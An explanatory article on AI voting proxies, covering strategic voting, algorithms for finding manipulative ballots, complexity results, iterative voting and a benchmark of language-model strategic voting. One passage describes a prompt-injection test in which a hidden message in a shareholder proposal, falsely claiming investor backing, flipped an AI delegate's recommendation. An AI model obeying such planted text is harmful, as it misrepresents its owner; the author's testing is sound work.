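# Strategic voting, bargaining and collusion among AI voting proxies

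## What an AI voting proxy is and what it has to decide

An AI voting proxy is a software agent that casts votes for one person, its owner. Researchers have proposed such agents since at least 2018, mostly because modern societies make far more decisions than any citizen can follow, and a program that has learned a citizen's views could vote when the citizen has no time to. A proxy can also exchange messages with other people's proxies, which allows a good deal of bargaining that voters at a polling station don't do.

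Suppose nine households share a courtyard and vote on whether to put a playground, a bicycle shed or a garden in it. Their voting rule, the procedure that turns ballots into a result, is plurality: each household marks one option, and the option with the most marks wins, with a coin toss to settle a tie. Four households want the playground and four want the shed. The ninth belongs to Nadia, who wants the garden most, could live with the shed and dislikes the playground. If she marks the garden, she casts a sincere ballot, one that reports her true preferences, and a coin toss decides between her second choice and her last. She could instead cast a strategic ballot, one that departs from her preferences to get a result she likes better, by marking the shed, which would then win five to four.

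A proxy for Nadia would face the same choice, but it could also misrepresent her by accident. If it misread her emails and wrongly inferred that she loves playgrounds, its ballot would depart from her preferences because of an error, not a strategy. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case. It proposes AI representatives for people who own shares through investment funds, and suggests that such software might eventually predict how an investor would vote with far more time and knowledge. That ballot could contradict what the investor says today without being strategic, because it isn't chosen to exploit how other people vote. Whether a ballot is sincere therefore depends on whether the owner wants it to reflect their current preferences or the ones they would have if better informed.

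Their proposal also shows what a sincere proxy needs. For each investor, the software takes two inputs, the investor's preferences and the text of a proposal, and returns the probability that the investor would support it. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of the money and adds the results. Suppose three investors hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a fund, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Support is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.12, or 63 per cent. If the fund first rounds each investor to a yes or no, support is 70 per cent. No investor's probability depends on what the others are doing. A strategic proxy needs two further inputs, the voting rule and an estimate of the other ballots, and it could exploit the unrounded version by exaggerating. If it is 90 per cent sure of its owner's support, it does more for the owner's side by reporting 100 per cent.

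### Citizens in command of a superintelligence

In the most demanding use for proxies, which nobody has built, citizens would jointly command an obedient superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. They would have to decide, for example, how the AI should divide its effort between medicine and energy, or what risk of accident to accept in a new kind of reactor. These questions would come up constantly, and many would depend on technical points that few voters could judge.

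Existing institutions already produce more questions than voters can handle. The 114th US Congress considered more than 6,000 bills in the House and more than 3,000 in the Senate, and passed over 300 laws, according to César Hidalgo's talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*. Few people take part even when the agenda is much smaller. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) reports that 8 per cent of eligible citizens voted when Madrid held an online vote on renovating one of its main squares. The fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for how it votes their shares, and Fulay and colleagues report that 2 per cent opted in. Grandi connects the Madrid figure with the paradox of voting, in which the effort of casting a ballot outweighs the voter's expected gain because one ballot almost never changes the result. A proxy cuts that effort to nearly nothing, though it doesn't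 make the ballot count for more, and its advocates therefore expect it to succeed where online voting disappointed.

The advocates disagree about how many other problems must be solved first. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) makes its whole scheme conditional on engineers first fixing the errors, biases and fabrications of current AI systems. Even if engineers met that demanding condition, questions of strategy and bargaining would remain, because a proxy that has perfect information about its owner still has to choose between Nadia's two ballots.

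### From voting avatars to personal political proxies

Grandi, a computer scientist in Toulouse, introduced his "voting avatars" with a short story. Sylvia receives a political agenda every morning and usually ignores it. Her avatar has already searched for opinions, consulted influential avatars and prepared her votes, and it revises them during the day as debates and related votes unfold. It has learned from the votes she casts herself each month, from her emails and from conversations in which she corrects it. Sylvia has left the "strategic voting" button unchecked, "like most of her friends claim to do", though nobody in the story can tell who has checked it. Grandi mentions strategic voting as a promising field of application but says little about what would happen if everyone voted strategically through their avatars.

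Hidalgo, who builds platforms for public data, reached a similar idea in January 2018 and named it augmented democracy. In his talk, he imagines a senate with one software agent for each citizen. Citizens would pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, then let the agent vote on its own, have it ask before every vote, or choose something in between. His answers to common questions in *Augmented Democracy* are more cautious than the talk's title. He wants unofficial, non-binding experiments in which a "digital twin" predicts how its user would vote on a bill before parliament. He also points out that if every twin copied the local congressman, the result would be the present system.

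Hidalgo expects compromise to come from people redrafting bills in response to vote totals, not from twins negotiating with each other. He gives the example of a bill that 30 per cent of people support and 25 per cent reject while the rest abstain. Somebody would then rewrite it and try again until it had enough support. Because a twin predicts its user's vote, it would cast a strategic ballot only where the user would have done so.

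Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo later tested the prediction step in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*. They asked participants which policies they preferred from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They then trained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to predict choices held back from the training data. The models beat a rule that assumed each citizen always sides with one candidate's proposals. This is a modest benchmark, but it is relevant to the idea's main promise, which is to represent people whose views don't all match one party's.

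By 2025, proposals had become bolder about what proxies might do together. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, starts with software that advises on ballot measures and ends with a "massive legislature" in which millions of proxies debate and then vote. It criticizes ballot measures as rigid because voters, unlike legislators, cannot negotiate, trade or refine a text. If proxies are to fix that, they will have to do some negotiating and trading themselves. Lavi's version gives each citizen one agent and lets the owner decide how much freedom it has. She compares the agent to a hired lawyer, whom people usually expect to do more than state their wishes.

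### What exists in 2026

The largest deployment so far advises on how to vote company shares. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, cut its ties with ISS and Glass Lewis, the two dominant firms that advise big shareholders on how to vote. Fortune (2026) reported that it would rely instead on an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, the bank uses the platform to manage its votes on US companies, while the AI analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Some coverage gave the impression that the AI would cast the votes itself, which went further than the company memo. Proxy IQ also serves a single institution, so it lacks the one-to-one tie between owner and proxy.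 Fulay and colleagues want representatives for individual shareholders that would have this tie, but these remain a proposal.

Plans for proxies that cast ballots themselves come mostly from cryptocurrency, where decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already govern themselves by online votes. The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, plans digital twins that would vote for its members. NEAR's governance system, House of Stake, gives people votes in proportion to the tokens they lock up, so a twin's voting power would depend on its member's locked tokens, unlike a citizen's equal vote in an election. An update on the House of Stake forum invited volunteers to test AI-based governance tools. Early in 2026, House of Stake announced joint research with Stanford OpenLab on AI agents in governance, with prototypes still to be presented to the community.

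Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar proposal in February 2026. In a passage reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he wrote that governance involves "many thousands of decisions to make, involving many domains of expertise", and that people should use personal language models to cope. These agents would vote on their users' behalf, with cryptographic protections to keep each user's data private and hide how the user voted.

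Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a small adviser that a political scientist built for himself. He gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed, an account of his views on corporate governance. He then asked it about a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own. Next, he added a message to the proposal that the model could read but people could not see. The message falsely claimed that major investors backed the proposal, and the model changed its recommendation to yes. He found this trick in about ten minutes, and he does not intend to let his delegate vote unsupervised soon.

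The systems in use today advise, and the ones meant to vote are still plans, although researchers have let AI representatives take part in group decisions on experimental platforms such as Habermolt. But an AI that advises is effectively a voting proxy if its owner approves every suggestion without reading it. Advice can also have a large effect when other people make the final decisions. Free Systems cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS might shift a shareholder vote by 20 percentage points.

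### What proxies change

Replacing a human voter with software changes what the voter knows about other ballots, how much it can calculate, how easily it can communicate, and whether others can check its promises.

Strategic voting depends first on information about how others will vote. Nadia gained by marking the shed only because the other households were split four to four. If the playground had led five to three, her switch would have achieved nothing. Human voters rely on polls and hunches, while Sylvia's avatar follows related votes all day. Hidalgo's system would publish the predicted support for each bill and how that support is spread geographically. He offers these figures to help public debate, but they are also the information a strategic voter needs.

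With nine households and three options, Nadia can do the sums in her head. A ballot that asks voters to rank twenty options allows about 2.4 quintillion different rankings, and no human compares even a tiny fraction of them. Theorists of voting have still long assumed perfectly rational voters. Grandi concedes that this limits how well their theorems apply to people, but argues that the problem is "absent, or less severe" among artificial agents. He is probably right about calculation, but the ten-minute attack on the home-made delegate suggests that artificial agents can still have poor judgement. A proxy that computes a flawless strategy from planted information will serve its owner worse than a sincere vote would.

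Communication matters because most deals between voters fail for being too much trouble to arrange. Nadia might knock on eight doors, but she won't call a million strangers about a reactor standard. Proxies can send messages with almost no effort, and can go back and revise. Grandi sees this as an opportunity for iterative voting, in which the same electorate votes repeatedly, and everyone can change their ballot between rounds, until a result with wider support emerges. People wouldn't put up with so many rounds, but proxies could run through them while their owners slept, and would learn more from each round about how the others vote.

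AI proxies may differ most from human voters in whether their promises can be enforced. In a secret ballot, a neighbour can promise Nadia a vote and then vote as he likes. Lavi points to smart contracts as one way round this. These are programs on a blockchain that carry out their own terms once the conditions are met. If the voting system allowed it, two proxies could place their ballots in such a program, which would release both or neither, so neither owner would have to trust the other.

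Whether a voting system should allow it is disputed. Buterin wants each voter to prove a right to vote without revealing how they voted, to guard against coercion and bribery. That secrecy would also stop an honest trading partner from checking that the other side had kept its word. Lavi is less concerned about anonymity, arguing that people need it mainly against powerful, undemocratic regimes and may stop needing it once power is spread among all citizens. Her argument addresses fear of the state but not bribery, and a citizen's vote may be well worth buying when citizens hold the power. Grandi lists vote buying among the open problems of his avatars.

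### The three decisions

Every proxy has to decide how to mark the ballot, which it can do without contacting anyone. In Nadia's case, this is the original choice between the garden and the shed. In Grandi's story, the owner makes this decision once, with a button, for all future votes.

A proxy that can talk to others must also decide whether to exchange promises. Suppose the playground leads the shed by five to three, so Nadia cannot stop it alone. The households are also voting on whether to repaint the stairwell, which one family backing the playground badly wants and Nadia mildly opposes. Her proxy could offer to vote for repainting if the family marks the shed. With Nadia's own mark added, the shed would win five to four. Nadia and the family would each get what they care about more, but the four households that still want the playground would lose it through a deal they had no part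 in.

Finally, a proxy has to decide whether to join a bloc, a group of proxies whose votes move together. Suppose the playground has four supporters, the shed three and the garden two. If Nadia alone switches from the garden to the shed, the shed ties with the playground and a coin toss decides. If both garden households switch, the shed wins. Acting together helps them here, but each proxy gives up some freedom to follow its own owner on the next question, when the two households may want different things. A bloc can also form without any agreement, because proxies that run on the same few companies' models may end up voting alike without communicating.

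## How a proxy finds a strategic ballot

Nadia could see at a glance from the other eight ballots that she should mark the shed. When voters rank all the options, such opportunities are harder to spot, and a proxy has to search for them. For example, suppose five voters are choosing among options A, B, C and D under the Borda count, which gives an option 3 points for each ballot that ranks it first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Three voters rank the options B, A, C, D, and the other two rank them A, B, C, D. If everyone votes sincerely, B wins with 13 points, while A gets 12, C gets 5 and D gets 0.

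The two A supporters can't give A more points, because they already rank it first, but they can take points from B. If one supporter's proxy submits A, C, D, B instead, the totals are A 12, B 11, C 6 and D 1, and A wins. The ballot puts B last even though the proxy's owner considers B second-best.

### Which voting rules are open to manipulation

Switching to another rule wouldn't remove the problem. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take a complete ranking from every voter and return a single winner. As stated in Mossel and Rácz (2011), *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, every such rule under which at least three options can win is manipulable, unless it is a dictatorship, where the result depends on one voter's ballot alone. A rule is manipulable if, for at least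 one combination of true rankings, some voter can get a winner they prefer by changing only their own ballot. A rule that isn't manipulable is called strategyproof.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible results. With two, a majority vote is strategyproof, so a proxy voting on a single yes-or-no proposal has no strategic ballot to find. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) describes an exception when preferences are "single-peaked". The options then lie along a line, such as levels of accident risk in a reactor, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Some rules, such as choosing the median of the voters' favourites, then give nobody a reason to misreport. The ways to divide a superintelligence's effort between medicine, energy and a dozen other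 fields have no such natural order. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't prevent strategic voting either, because Gibbard also proved that under any non-dictatorial procedure with three or more possible results and no element of chance, a voter's best move sometimes depends on what the others do.

A voting rule is manipulable if even one combination of ballots gives a voter an incentive to misreport, even if that combination would come up once in a billion elections. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) points out that the theorem therefore tells us little about how often voters have such an incentive or how hard it is to recognise. The theorem also does not explain how a voter would learn what the other ballots contain.

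### The search

To find its best ballot, a proxy first estimates how the others will vote. In the Borda example, suppose it correctly expects three ballots of B, A, C, D and one of A, B, C, D. Those ballots give A 9 points, B 11, C 4 and D 0. The proxy then works out the result of every ballot it could cast, which for four options means 24 rankings.

| Position of A and B on the proxy's ballot | Number of ballots | Points for A | Points for B | Result |
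|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B last | 2 | 12 | 11 | A wins |
| A first, B third | 2 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| A second, B last | 2 | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| Any other | 18 | – | – | B wins |

Finally, it picks a ballot that leads to the result its owner likes best, here A, C, D, B or A, D, C, B.

The chosen ballot can backfire if the proxy's estimate of the other votes is wrong. Suppose C is more popular than the proxy believes: two of the other voters rank B, C, A, D, one ranks C, B, A, D and one ranks A, C, B, D. With a sincere ballot, B would win with 11 points to C's 10 and A's 9. The strategic ballot A, C, D, B gives C 11 points and A and B 9 each, so C wins and the proxy's owner gets their third choice instead of their second.

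To decide under this kind of uncertainty, the proxy needs the strength of its owner's preferences as well as their ranking. Say A is worth 10 to the owner, B 6 and C 2. The strategic ballot gains 4 if the first estimate is right and loses 4 if the second is. If those are the only two possibilities, the strategic ballot has a positive expected gain only when the first is more likely. The B supporters' proxies could also be running the same search, and then no estimate based on sincere rankings would be right.

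The number of possible ranked ballots grows quickly with the number of options, from 120 with five to 720 with six and about 3.6 million with ten. But Conitzer and Sandholm note in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that when the number of options is small and fixed, a lone manipulator who knows the other votes can try every ballot. Extra voters add little work, because each trial only requires counting the votes again.

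When there are many options, a proxy can search for a strategic ballot without checking most of the possible ballots. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a method in which the manipulator picks an option it wants to win and ranks it first. It then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining option that can go there without beating the favourite. If no option fits at some point, no ballot can make the favourite win.

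In the example, the proxy ranks A first, which gives A 12 points. It can't rank B second because B would reach 13, but it can rank C second because C would reach only 6. Ranking B third would tie B with A, so to make A win outright, the proxy ranks D third and B last. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this method works for plurality, for the Borda count and for several rules based on head-to-head contests. With twenty options, there are 2.4 quintillion possible ballots, but the method needs at most 400 checks for each option the proxy might try to elect. The proxy would start with its owner's first choice and work down the list until it found an option it could elect.

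### Computational difficulty as a defence

According to *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), Bartholdi and colleagues had hoped to show the opposite, that a rule could be manipulable in principle but safe in practice because nobody could work out the strategic ballot in time. They found one such rule, second-order Copeland, which uses a tie-break from chess tournaments. The Copeland rule scores each option by its head-to-head victories minus its defeats. The second-order version breaks a tie by adding up the scores of the options that each tied option has beaten.

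The shortcut fails here because moving one option up the ballot can also raise the scores of its rivals. Counting the votes remains easy, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a strategic ballot is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for any NP-complete problem that is guaranteed to stay practical as the problem grows, and an efficient method for one would lead to efficient methods for all of them.

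In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for a much better-known rule, the single transferable vote. When there is one winner, the rule is also called instant-runoff voting. It removes the option with the fewest first places, passes its ballots to their next choices, and repeats until one option is left. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009) explains that the rule seemed unusually well protected because it has several rounds and is hard to manipulate even for a single voter who knows every other ballot. Many other rules are hard to manipulate only when votes carry different weights or the other ballots are uncertain.

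NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that a strategic ballot is hard to find in ordinary cases, because it describes only the worst cases of a problem as it grows without limit. When a council chooses among six options under instant-runoff voting, for example, a proxy has only 720 ballots to test. If this defence worked, it would be useful against voting proxies, because it targets their advantage over people in calculation.

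Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested larger elections using votes sampled from several sources, including random rankings and real elections. In almost every election, it was easy to compute how one voter could manipulate the result or to prove that one voter couldn't. Single transferable voting had looked like one of the hardest rules to manipulate, so the finding badly weakens the case for relying on computational complexity to prevent manipulation.

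Might some other rule be hard to manipulate in typical cases as well as the worst ones? Mossel and Rácz looked for an answer that would cover every rule at once. They assumed that each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. They then measured a rule's distance from the nearest non-manipulable rule by ε, the share of ranking combinations on which the two give different winners. With n voters and k options, where k is at least three, the chance that somebody can manipulate is at least

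ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶).

Because n and k appear in this minimum only as fixed powers, opportunities for manipulation can't shrink exponentially as the election grows under any rule that isn't already close to a non-manipulable one. A manipulator can also find them without much ingenuity. Mossel and Rácz prove a similar minimum for the chance that a randomly chosen voter gains by randomly shuffling four neighbouring options on the ballot.

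The formula is useless as a forecast, though. For five voters, four options and ε = 0.1, the minimum chance it guarantees is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. Mossel and Rácz say that their bound isn't tight and that they did not try to optimise it. The bound also assumes random rankings, but real opinions are far from random. Faliszewski and Procaccia raised that objection to earlier results of this kind and did not call the matter settled. Even so, all the work they surveyed suggested that no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate.

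### Learning to manipulate from a poll

Not knowing the other ballots may limit a proxy more than the difficulty of calculating a strategic ballot. Holliday and colleagues tested this by training more than 100,000 small neural networks, each acting as one strategic voter among sincere ones, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received numbers showing how much its voter liked each candidate, and one of six kinds of polling information. Some received only the name of the candidate who would win if everyone voted sincerely, while others received each candidate's number of first-place votes or the winner of each head-to-head contest. The network then produced a ranking to submit.

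During training, the researchers used the complete ballots to work out which rankings would have been best, and the networks learned to pick those rankings from the poll alone. The researchers trained networks of 26 sizes because they took the size needed to learn a manipulation as a sign of its difficulty. They scored each network by its average gain over a sincere ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who could see every ballot.

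The experiment tested eight voting rules: plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting and five rules that elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Holliday and colleagues generated preferences in three ways. With two of them, large enough networks learned to gain by voting strategically under all eight rules when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Borda was among the most vulnerable rules. Adding the margins of victory barely helped the networks, except under Borda and a related rule that falls back on it.

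First-place counts, the information that most opinion polls provide, were much less useful. With six candidates, networks given these counts could manipulate plurality but almost no other voting rule.

Under instant-runoff voting, an ideal manipulator could gain quite a lot, while networks with limited information gained little in absolute terms. Yet a network that knew only the sincere winner still achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain. The same information was nearly worthless, or even harmful, under two of the Condorcet rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, which were the least manipulable rules overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Split Cycle resolves circular majorities by ignoring the weakest victory in each circle. When the researchers placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, with voters preferring nearby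 candidates, even the best networks couldn't gain from strategic voting under either rule.

Nanson, another Condorcet rule in the set, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. Networks still learned to gain by manipulating it in two of the three kinds of election, which is more evidence against relying on computational complexity to prevent manipulation.

It is doubtful how far the low scores would carry over to real proxies, because these networks had to turn a poll into a ballot in one step. A more capable proxy could simulate thousands of elections that fit the poll, try each of its ballots in all of them and submit the one with the best average result. Holliday and colleagues note that this is feasible when a poll gives only the candidates' order by first-place votes. It is much harder when the poll gives exact head-to-head margins, because very few simulated elections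 will match them. A proxy that follows public debates and past votes might also start with better information than any of the six polls. The networks' profits are therefore closer to the minimum a good proxy could achieve than to the maximum.

### Language models as strategic voters

Personal proxies would probably run on large language models, and researchers know much less about how well those find strategic ballots. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) test this with a benchmark of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule, and must reply with a ballot. Only half the elections contain an opportunity to manipulate, so the benchmark measures restraint as well as skill.

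The five rules are plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting, Copeland and approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find acceptable. For each election, a program the researchers call an oracle tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals. It records which ballots would improve the result for the model's side and which would improve it most. Only the effect of the model's ballot counts, so nobody has to judge its explanations.

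Each election comes with four versions of the instructions. The sincere version requires a ballot that follows the true preferences. The strategic version allows any valid ballot and sets the goal of getting the best possible winner. The civic version states that honest voting matters for collective decisions. The expert version describes the model as a specialist in computational social choice who must find the most effective ballot. The maker of a proxy could use sentences like these to build the "strategic voting" button in Grandi's story, so it matters how reliably they change the model's behaviour.

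Where an opportunity exists, the discovery rate is the share of elections in which the model's ballot improves the result, and the optimal rate is the share in which it gets the best result available. The near-miss rate covers ballots that depart from the true preferences but gain nothing. Where there is no opportunity, any departure counts as a false manipulation. The benchmark also records invalid ballots. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculated what three simple ways of voting would score:

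| Way of voting | Discovery | Optimal | Near miss | False manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sincere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Oracle's best ballot | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Random voting does surprisingly well because several ballots often achieve the same result. A random ballot is profitable in 29.9 per cent of the manipulable elections under instant-runoff voting, but in only 12.8 per cent under Borda. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would be doing better than chance under Borda but worse than chance under instant-runoff voting.

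These baselines are the only results so far. The researchers planned to collect 9,600 responses from four model configurations, but their paper reports none. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a run on current models. The researchers' hypotheses, for instance that models will manipulate plurality more successfully than instant-runoff voting, remain untested on this benchmark.

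When results appear, high rates of near misses or false manipulations will need careful reading, because they might reflect careless ordering more than failed attempts at strategy. In the paper's example of a plurality vote, the other two voters rank a and b first, one each, ties go to a, and the model's true ranking is c, b, a. The best the model can do is put b first, which makes b win. If it submits c, a, b instead, the effect is the same as that of a sincere ballot, because plurality counts only first choices. That ballot still counts as a near miss under the benchmark's definitions.

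The test also limits each reply to 256 tokens, the small chunks of text that language models produce, and asks for the ballot alone, so it measures how well a model can simulate an election with little room to reason. There would be no reason to limit a working proxy this way. If it can run code, it can do the oracle's search itself, which takes a fraction of a second for five voters. Low scores on the benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that proxies can't vote strategically. Their willingness to do so under a civic or sincere instruction would be more informative, because it doesn't depend on whether they can run code.

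### What a lone proxy gains

The experiments use tiny elections because a single ballot almost never changes the result of a large election. Holliday and colleagues therefore think manipulation by one voter matters mainly in committees and boards.

Suppose the vote on Nadia's courtyard were city-wide, with a million other people voting for either the playground or the shed, and her proxy considered every split between 45 and 55 per cent equally likely. The chance of an exact tie would then be about 1 in 100,000. In a tie, marking the shed instead of the garden gives the shed a certain win rather than a coin toss. If Nadia values the shed $1,000 more than the playground, the switch gains her $500 in a tie and half a cent on average.

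With more precise polling, her proxy would usually find that its choice doesn't matter. If each of the million voters independently had a 51 per cent chance of backing the playground, the chance of a tie would be less than one in 10⁸⁰. Faliszewski and Procaccia report that, under Borda and similar rules, even a group of manipulators almost always fails if it is far smaller than the square root of the number of other voters, which is 1,000 for a million voters.

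A strategic proxy in a mass election is therefore worth almost nothing to one owner, though it also costs almost nothing to run. But Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out that once an expert has written a voting algorithm, any number of agents can use it, including those of people who know nothing about strategy, so Nadia's proxy is probably not the only one in the city that has it.

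## What happens when every proxy votes strategically

In the five-voter Borda election, one A supporter's proxy could make A win by ranking B last, as long as the other four ballots were sincere. If all five proxies rank their owner's main rival last, the three working for B supporters submit B, C, D, A, and the two working for A supporters submit A, C, D, B. A gets 6 points, B 9, C 10 and D 5. C wins, although all five owners prefer both A and B to C.

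If the proxies can revise their ballots, C's victory won't last. Any B supporter's proxy can submit B, D, A, C instead, and B then wins with 9 points to C's 8. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no proxy can help its owner by changing its ballot alone. The B supporters have their favourite, and the A supporters' ballots already put A first and B last.

The ballots might also stop changing before C gets ahead. In the next table, the proxies start from sincere ballots and respond to each other one at a time.

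| Change of ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all sincere) | 12 | 13 | 5 | 0 | B |
| One A supporter's proxy submits A, C, D, B | 12 | 11 | 6 | 1 | A |
| One B supporter's proxy submits B, C, D, A | 10 | 11 | 7 | 2 | B |
| The other A supporter's proxy submits A, C, D, B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | A |
| Another B supporter's proxy submits B, D, C, A | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | B |

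The changes stop there, with four insincere ballots and the same winner as at the start. If both A supporters' proxies had made their first move at the same time, however, A would have had 12 points and B 9. A single ballot can take at most 2 points from A, so no B supporter's proxy could have reversed the result alone, and A would have won even though three of the five owners rank B first. The same preferences can therefore produce A, B or C, depending on which proxies move, when they move and whether they can respond.

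### Declared-strategy voting

In the 1990s Lorrie Cranor, a doctoral student at Washington University in St Louis, proposed moving this adjustment inside the voting system. Under what Cranor called declared-strategy voting, voters state their preferences and a computer votes strategically for each of them (*Declared-Strategy Voting*, 1996).

In the basic form of declared-strategy voting, a voter submits a rule for choosing a ballot. Cranor's chapter *Declared-Strategy Voting System Design* gives an example from the 1992 US presidential election. A supporter of Ross Perot who preferred Bill Clinton to George Bush could have told the computer to vote for Perot if he had more votes than Clinton so far, and otherwise for Clinton. Few people could write a good rule for a complicated election, so Cranor also designed a program that derives one from a voter's ratings of the options.

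The program needs to know which ties are likely, because an extra vote matters only when it makes or breaks one. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, explains that it treats each option's current share of the vote as the middle of a bell curve of possible final shares. From these curves it calculates tᵢⱼ, the chance that a tie, if there is one, will be between options i and j. If uᵢ is the voter's rating of option i, the value of voting for i is

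Σⱼ tᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ).

Suppose Nadia rates the garden 10, the shed 6 and the playground 0. The program assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a tie between the shed and the playground, and 5 per cent to a tie between each of the other two pairs. A mark for the shed is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.2, while a mark for the garden is worth 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7, so the program marks the shed.

In a city-wide vote, the program would make the same choice for every garden supporter, however little each stood to gain. If 45 per cent of voters wanted the playground, 30 per cent the shed and 25 per cent the garden, sincere plurality voting would elect the playground. If the program moved all the garden supporters' votes to the shed, the shed would win with 55 per cent. If the shed supporters also like the playground least, universal strategic voting prevents a majority from getting its last choice.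 In the Borda election, by contrast, it gave everyone an option they liked less.

Cranor describes two ways to turn the voters' strategies into ballots. In ballot-by-ballot mode, the computer takes voters in random order, works out each one's ballot from the running tally, and adds it to the count. It has no information when it chooses the first ballot and complete information when it chooses the last, so the order can affect who wins. In batch mode, the computer starts from everyone's sincere ballots, works out all the strategic ballots together, recounts, and repeats until nothing changes. This avoids the random order, but it may never end, so somebody has to pick an arbitrary stopping point. If the computer chose each voter's best reply to the previous count, batch mode would elect A in the Borda example, because both A supporters' ballots would change in the first round.

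A small British software company had tried something similar by hand. Its managing director wanted to cut the recreational discussion groups on the company's server from about 300 to about 100, so he gave each of his five employees 100 votes to distribute. They disliked the result because some groups got far more votes than they needed while others just missed the cut. Several repeat votes didn't satisfy them. Finally he had them vote one after another in random order, each seeing the earlier votes, and everyone was content. Cranor thinks another order would probably have given a slightly different list.

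She expected declared-strategy voting to make informed and uninformed voters more equal. In an ordinary election, voters who follow the polls and know how to use them can cast more effective ballots than voters who don't. Her program would use the same information and method for everyone. Voters could also say what they really wanted, and how strongly, without wasting their votes. But Cranor (1996) accepted, in a conference paper with her adviser Ron Cytron, that the system was still "somewhat manipulable". A voter who knew the others' preferences and some game theory could plan for how the others would respond, which the program didn't do.

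Personal proxies might equalise voters less than Cranor's central computer would, because they could come from competing makers and use different estimates. Owners of better software might then have the advantage that well-informed voters have today.

### Whether the adjusting ends

Grandi saw avatars as an opportunity for iterative voting, but the ballot changes don't always end. In *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues considered plurality elections in which voters see the current totals and change their ballots one at a time. Each voter switches to a "best reply", the option they like most among those their vote can make win. If all votes count equally and a fixed order of options settles ties, the changes always end, whatever the starting ballots. If the starting ballots are sincere, the changes end after at most m × k steps for m options and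 k voters, which is 27 steps for three options and nine households.

The outcome also stays close to the sincere one. If the process starts from sincere ballots, the only possible winners are the sincere winner, an option tied with it or an option one vote behind. In a mass election, the winner usually leads by more than one vote, so the process would end before any votes changed. Cranor's program would still change votes in such an election, because it acts on the chance that the totals are wrong.

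Even under plurality, proxies may never stop changing their votes if they move simultaneously. In a smaller courtyard with four households, suppose two want the playground. Nadia wants the garden most and the shed second, and her neighbour wants the shed most and the garden second. Sincere voting gives the playground two marks and the others one each. Nadia's proxy can force a tie with the playground by marking the shed, and the neighbour's proxy can do the same by marking the garden. If both switch at once, the totals stay the same, and both proxies have the same reason to switch back. Meir and colleagues use an election of this form to show that simultaneous changes can go on for ever.

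Unequal votes, such as those of shareholders and NEAR's token holders, can also keep ballots changing forever, even with only three voters making best replies one at a time. The same can happen when voters return to a sincere ballot whenever a strategic one gains them nothing, which sounds like a sensible instruction for a proxy. Meir and colleagues found that two such voters can be enough.

Under the Borda count, best replies can cycle even when votes count equally and voters take orderly turns. Lev and Rosenschein (2012), in *Convergence of Iterative Voting*, give an example with two voters and four options, W, X, Y and Z, where a tie among all four would go to X. One owner's true ranking is W, X, Y, Z and the other's is Y, Z, X, W.

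| First owner's ballot | Second owner's ballot | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X, W | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Y |
| X, W, Z, Y | Y, Z, X, W | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | X |
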